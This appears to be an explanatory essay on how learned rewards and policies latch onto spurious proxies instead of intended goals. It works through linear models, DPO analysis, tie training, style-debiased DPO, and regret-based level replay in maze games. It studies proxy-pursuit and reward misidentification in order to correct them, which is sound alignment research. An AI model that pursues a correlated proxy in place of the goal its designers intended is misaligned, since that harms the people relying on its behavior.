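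A penalty that barely changes the sum of the two weights can nearly eliminate the difference between them. With r = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the sum is 0.95 but the difference is only 0.09, so the weights are about (0.52, 0.43). With λ = 0.001, they are about (0.95, 0.05). The difference is exactly half its intended value when λ = 1 − r, and 1 − r is twice the fraction of rooms that separate the goal from the proxy.

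| Correlation r | Separating rooms | Weights, λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | (0.99, 0.00) | (0.95, 0.04) | (0.73, 0.23) |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.52, 0.43) |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.54, 0.45) | (0.48, 0.47) |
| 1 | none | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.48, 0.48) |

Without a penalty, the weights are (1, 0) for every r below 1, however close. At r = 1 the minimum-norm solution jumps to (0.5, 0.5). The reason is visible in the average squared error, which is

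(1 + r)/2 × (w_g + w_p − 1)² + (1 − r)/2 × (w_g − w_p − 1)².

The equal split has an error of (1 − r)/2, or 0.005 when r = 0.99. All of it comes from the separating rooms, where the equal split predicts 0 instead of +1 or −1. An unpenalized fit eliminates this error however small it is, unless r = 1 and the error is already zero. A ridge penalty weighs the error against the sum of squared weights, which is half as large for the equal split as for the unpenalized fit. As separating rooms become rarer, the error shrinks relative to this reduction in squared weights, so the penalized weights move smoothly toward equality.

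### How slowly the weights separate

Even without a penalty, gradient descent also first reaches a nearly equal split. The error in the sum of the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and the error in their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.99, the error in the difference shrinks 199 times more slowly.

| Steps (step size 0.1, starting from zero) | Weights | Average squared error |
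|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 20 | (0.50, 0.48) | 0.005 |
| 693 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.00001 |

After 20 steps the error has fallen by 99.5%, and a designer watching the training curve could reasonably stop training. The model would then give tiles almost as much weight as coins.

Noise in the scores has a similar effect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 1,000 rooms gives the sum of the weights to within about 0.03 but their difference only to within about 0.45. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum takes 199 times as many rooms. Enough data will still separate the weights, which is impossible under perfect correlation.

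### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a model learning from comparisons can keep relying on a proxy even when it has unlimited data and the proxy is not perfectly correlated with the goal.

Moya and colleagues study a log-linear policy, which chooses each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They call features causal if they determine how good a response is, and spurious otherwise. To get an explicit solution for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they replace the logistic function with the straight line 1/2 + z/4, which is accurate when the reward difference z is small.

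Take one goal feature and one proxy. Let x be the amount by which the preferred response exceeds the rejected one on the goal, let y be the same for the proxy, and write E for the average over comparisons. If the weights start at zero and DPO's scaling constant is 1, their solution satisfies

E[x²] w_g + E[xy] w_p = 2E[x]
E[xy] w_g + E[y²] w_p = 2E[y].

Solving for the proxy's weight gives

w_p = 2(E[x²] E[y] − E[xy] E[x]) / (E[x²] E[y²] − E[xy]²).

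The first term in the numerator contains the mean bias, E[y]. If preferred responses are longer on average, for example, the first gradient step raises the weight on length. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, depends on how closely goal and proxy differences go together. They prove that if E[y] or E[xy] is nonzero, the proxy's weight is nonzero unless the two terms cancel exactly.

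A model's loss of performance after the correlation changes has two parts. One comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The other comes from the weights the model would learn from infinitely many comparisons. If the proxy gets some of that weight, more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove the second part.

### When the two terms cancel

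The theorem's exception includes a common case. Suppose raters respond only to the goal, and the average proxy difference is k times the goal difference, whatever the size of the goal difference, as it is for normally distributed features. Then E[y] = k E[x] and E[xy] = k E[x²], so the numerator is zero and the proxy gets no weight, even at a correlation of 0.99.

The full logistic loss gives the same answer under weaker conditions. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to the goal, the expected loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones. As long as goal and proxy differences are not perfectly correlated, only one set of weights does this, and its proxy weight is zero. Logistic regression therefore recovers the intended weights as the number of comparisons grows. The straight-line approximation leads to the same conclusion where it is accurate,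 which is when preferences are weak. The probability of choosing a response then rises in proportion to the goal difference, and the two terms cancel for any distribution of features.

Such cases count as exceptional in the theorem because it treats the averages E[x], E[y] and E[xy] as if they could vary independently. They can't when raters respond only to the goal. A nonzero proxy weight in the limit therefore requires some further departure from this setup, and the experiments by Moya and colleagues contain several.

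In one set of linear experiments, the simulated raters' choices depend on the spurious features as well as the causal ones. This contradicts the paper's assumption that changing a spurious feature never changes a preference, and it makes a nonzero weight on those features the correct estimate. Another set has no raters. The researchers draw the feature differences from a distribution whose mean and covariance they choose, so the terms need not cancel.

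A third set comes closest to the assumptions, with correlated features and raters who respond only to the causal ones. The weight on the spurious features rose early in training and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to reward differences too large for their approximation. Mean bias could also explain the pattern if it raised the weight at first and further training was gradually undoing the increase.

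The most realistic exception is that the goal is measured imperfectly. If the model's goal features are noisy measurements of quality and the proxy carries additional information about quality, even the best possible predictor uses the proxy, so more data from the same source does not stop the model from relying on it.

The theorem does not cover perfect correlation, which makes the denominator zero. But in one example in the paper's appendix, a causal feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a spurious feature with a true weight of 0 always change together in the strict comparisons, those in which one item wins. The comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, so gradient descent from zero would give each 0.05. The researchers found that reliance on the spurious feature persisted as they added data, but here the cause is the undetermined split between the weights rather than the mechanism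 in the theorem.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy, tie training, that works whether or not the correlation is perfect. They add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and pick the winner of each pair at random. In the coin rooms, a tie would be two rooms with the same number of coins but different amounts of tile.

Random labels may look like pure noise, but they have a systematic effect. Let m be the difference in learned reward between the two responses. The average loss over the two possible labels is

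(1/2) log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1/2) log(1 + e^m) ≈ log 2 + m²/8.

The average loss on a pair of randomly labeled rooms is lowest when the model scores the rooms equally, at m = 0. Its loss is then 0.69 whichever room the label favors. If the model scores one room higher by m = 1, its loss is 0.31 when the label favors that room and 1.31 when it favors the other, for an average of 0.81. Since the rooms differ only in tiles, m is the tile's weight, w_p, times the difference in tiles, so the added loss amounts to a ridge penalty on that weight alone.

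The designer does not have to write this asymmetric penalty by hand, because it follows from judgments that certain rooms are equally good.

Under perfect correlation with no other penalty, a single tie is enough to select the weights (1, 0). If there is also an ordinary ridge penalty of strength λ, and the ties add a penalty of strength t on the tile's weight, the goal's share is

a = (λ + t)/(2λ + t).

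The share is 50% without ties, 67% when t = λ and 92% when t = 10λ.

For imperfect correlation, suppose a fraction f of the training pairs are ties, and let σ² be the average squared proxy difference within them. In the straight-line approximation, adding the ties multiplies the proxy's weight by

(1 − f)v / ((1 − f)v + fσ²),

where v = E[y²] − E[xy]²/E[x²] is the part of the proxy's variation that the goal does not account for. If goal and proxy are uncorrelated and σ² = E[y²] = 1, making 10% of the pairs ties reduces the proxy's weight by only 10%. At a correlation of 0.99, v is about 0.02, and the same ties reduce the weight by 85%. Ties have the most effect where ordinary comparisons say least about the proxy.

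Moya and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for several spurious features, with the whole variance of the proxy in place of v. The bound also assumes that ties do not strengthen the other forces acting on the spurious weights. Their linear experiments matched the bound. When the proxy varied five times as much in ties as in ordinary comparisons, the formula predicted that making half the comparisons ties would cut the spurious weights to 17% of their original size.

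Adding ties also reduced the distortion that the correlation had caused in the weights on the causal features. These weights moved toward the values that training on the causal features alone would give, until about 20% of the original distance remained. The method still worked with approximate ties, where the paired responses differed slightly in quality, with a variance of 0.1 in each causal feature compared with 5 in each spurious one.

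### Neural networks and hotels

Moya and colleagues also trained a neural network on features that a second, fixed network had scrambled, so that the causal and spurious features were no longer separate inputs. They tested it on pairs in which the usual correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70% with enough data, and accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall.

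The flat line at 25% is weaker evidence than it looks that more data does not help, because the goal in this experiment was hard to measure. Each of the ten causal features measured quality with a noise level of 1. The settings also list a single shortcut feature with a coefficient of 6 and a noise level of 0.15. If that coefficient multiplies quality, the shortcut measures quality with an error of about 0.025, while the average of all ten causal features has an error of about 0.32. The best predictor for the training distribution would then rely almost entirely on the shortcut.

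The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, such as building age and street number, did not matter, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true quality. The researchers used DPO on 5,000 comparisons, then tested the model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. Some runs included ties, which made up 30% of their training pairs.

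| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ strongly in spurious attributes | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties whose spurious attributes follow quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The last row controls for the extra data. Both kinds of tie add the same number of pairs, but those with a strong contrast give ten points higher accuracy when the correlation is reversed. In separate runs that varied the number of ties, accuracy under reversal rose from 64% with no ties to 86% when half of the pairs were ties, and about half of that gain came from the first 10%.

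The model trained without ties was 64% accurate under reversal, so it still followed quality more often than the spurious attributes when they conflicted. It had also seen each comparison only once. The calculation for gradient descent implies that a model at this stage could rely heavily on a proxy even if longer training would remove that reliance. The hotel experiment therefore shows that ties help under realistic training limits, but not that the reliance would persist with unlimited data and training.

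### What raters have to judge

One could object that tie training seems like cheating, because it removes a spurious correlation by changing the data to weaken it. It also requires someone to know which responses are equally good, and a designer who knew that might never have had the problem.

This change to the data is unusually easy to make, because a rater can call two responses equally good without identifying any spurious features. Giving the tied pairs random labels reduces the weight on any feature that differs within the pairs, including features nobody has thought of. Developers who let raters declare a tie could keep those pairs in the training set instead of discarding them.

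The designer can instead collect pairs in which the better response has less of the proxy. Each such pair reduces the proxy's weight more than a tie does, but the designer has to know what the proxy is. Too many of these pairs would also make the weight negative, and the model would then penalize long answers, for example, even when they were better. Ties stop affecting the weight once it reaches zero.

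The objection is stronger when the proxy is how good a response looks to the judge. Suppose a hurried rater is often fooled and a careful one less often. Pairs that the careful rater considers equal will still differ in how good they look at first glance, so training on them with random labels reduces the weight on first impressions. This training cannot correct mistakes that the careful rater also makes. If the careful rater misses a flaw in one response and considers the pair equal, the random labels teach the model to ignore that flaw.

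Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem. Designers who can list likely proxies, such as length or formatting, could rewrite responses to vary those features while keeping the content the same. Otherwise, they could pair responses from different prompts. A 2025 method called RRM also adds neutral pairs, but it trains a reward model to predict a tie for them instead of labeling them at random.

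### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are worth far more than others. The gradient from a tie is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × d,

where d is the difference in the spurious features and m is again the difference in learned reward. If the model is already indifferent between two responses, m is zero and training on them changes nothing.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this to choose ties from a larger pool. They first train a model on strict comparisons. For each candidate tie, they then estimate how much adding it would reduce the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the model's preferences. The estimate accounts for how the other weights readjust. Some ties increase reliance on the proxy, because reducing the weight on one spurious feature can shift weight to another. In linear models, the estimate got the direction of the effect right for 99.8%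 of ties.

This calculation takes a lot of compute for a large model and requires some measure of spurious reliance. A rule that takes less compute ranks ties by the size of m, which only requires running the model on each response. The researchers prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only m, provided that the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of covariance as in the training data.

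| Task | Ties chosen by size of m | Random ties needed for similar or lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

The table compares accuracy on tests with the correlation reversed. With 500 ties, the hotel model reached 92.1% when the researchers chose the ties by m and 74.6% when they chose them at random. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always correct, and in training it usually also contained more of one emoji. Accuracy on this task was 68.4% with ties chosen by m and 59.3% with random ones.

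The researchers made these ties by altering only attributes they knew to be spurious. Ties collected from human raters would include mistakes, and choosing the ties with the largest m could make this problem worse, because a large m may mean either that the model relies on a proxy or that one response really is better and the rater missed it.

### Style and content in language models

Before the current work on language models, Jeremy Tien and colleagues systematically studied spurious features in learned rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In several benchmark tasks, they learned rewards that predicted held-out preferences well but led to poor behavior when agents optimized them. Irrelevant "distractor" features, noisy preferences and incomplete observations made this worse.

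In language models, the distractors are often matters of style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) describe an extreme case that arises when developers teach a model new facts. They trained a model on documents that contained the facts, then applied DPO with a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the model's own answers were factually correct. In those pairs, the two answers differed only in length, format and wording, so DPO lowered the probability of correct answers because of their style. It did not improve the model's accuracy.

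Yamamoto and Kawahara had another language model identify the pairs that differ only in style, then reversed the preference in those pairs and gave each a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of pairs with a real factual difference. Suppose five pairs differ equally in style, but only two also differ factually. The three reversed pairs each get a weight of 2/3, so the total push toward the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. With this change, training on the same data improved accuracy. On a test about facts that change over time, the model answered 98.2% of questions correctly, including questions about the older facts.

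In the equations for w_g and w_p, this method sets the mean bias E[y] to zero, whereas tie training would give the style-only pairs random labels. The two methods have the same purpose but reach different solutions. With reversed labels, fact and style still go together in the factual pairs, so the solution gives style a negative weight, and a model trained for long enough would come to prefer its own style. With random labels, the solution gives style a weight of exactly zero. Yamamoto and Kawahara's guarantee that the push from style cancels holds only at the start of training, so they limit training to keep the model close to that point.

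### Making rare levels common

An agent that learns by reinforcement does not need comparisons or ties if the designer can reward it correctly in levels that separate the goal from the proxy, but such levels may be too rare to affect it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most a fraction ε of training levels separate the two, some policy that pursues only the proxy comes within ε of the best possible average reward. If 0.5% of levels separate them, that policy's average reward is at most 0.005 below the best possible, and an imperfect training process may never correct such a small difference.

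Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret on that level is high, so the level comes up more often in training. The designer does not have to know what the proxy is. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward on any mixture of the available levels is within ε of the best possible.

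In the linear model, raising the fraction of rooms that separate the goal from the proxy from 0.5% to 10% lowers their correlation from 0.99 to 0.8. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, this raises the goal's weight from 0.52 to 0.81 and lowers the proxy's from 0.43 to 0.14.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. They compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random, with two methods that favor high-regret levels. The simpler method stores these levels and replays them. The other also slightly edits stored levels to produce similar ones.

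| Game | Separating levels needed, ordinary training | Replay and editing, with exact regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 0.001% or less |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | 0.001% or less |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | 0.001% or less |

The smallest positive fraction the researchers tried was 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. The last column depends on knowing the highest reward achievable in each level, which they computed with an algorithm written for these games. In practice, a designer would have to estimate it, for example from the agent's best result so far in that level. With this estimate, the regret methods still did better than ordinary training in the two cheese games. In the corner game, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were separating.

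In the game with keys and chests, the regret estimate was so inaccurate that ordinary training did better than replay with editing. The separating levels had many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance. Its best past result was therefore low, which led the method to underestimate regret in the levels the agent most needed to practice.

If no training level separates the goal from the proxy, replay cannot find one. Editing can still succeed if the edits can create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. In the main experiments, the researchers deliberately used edits that could not do this. When they allowed edits that could, the agents learned to pursue the cheese even though every original training level had it in the corner.
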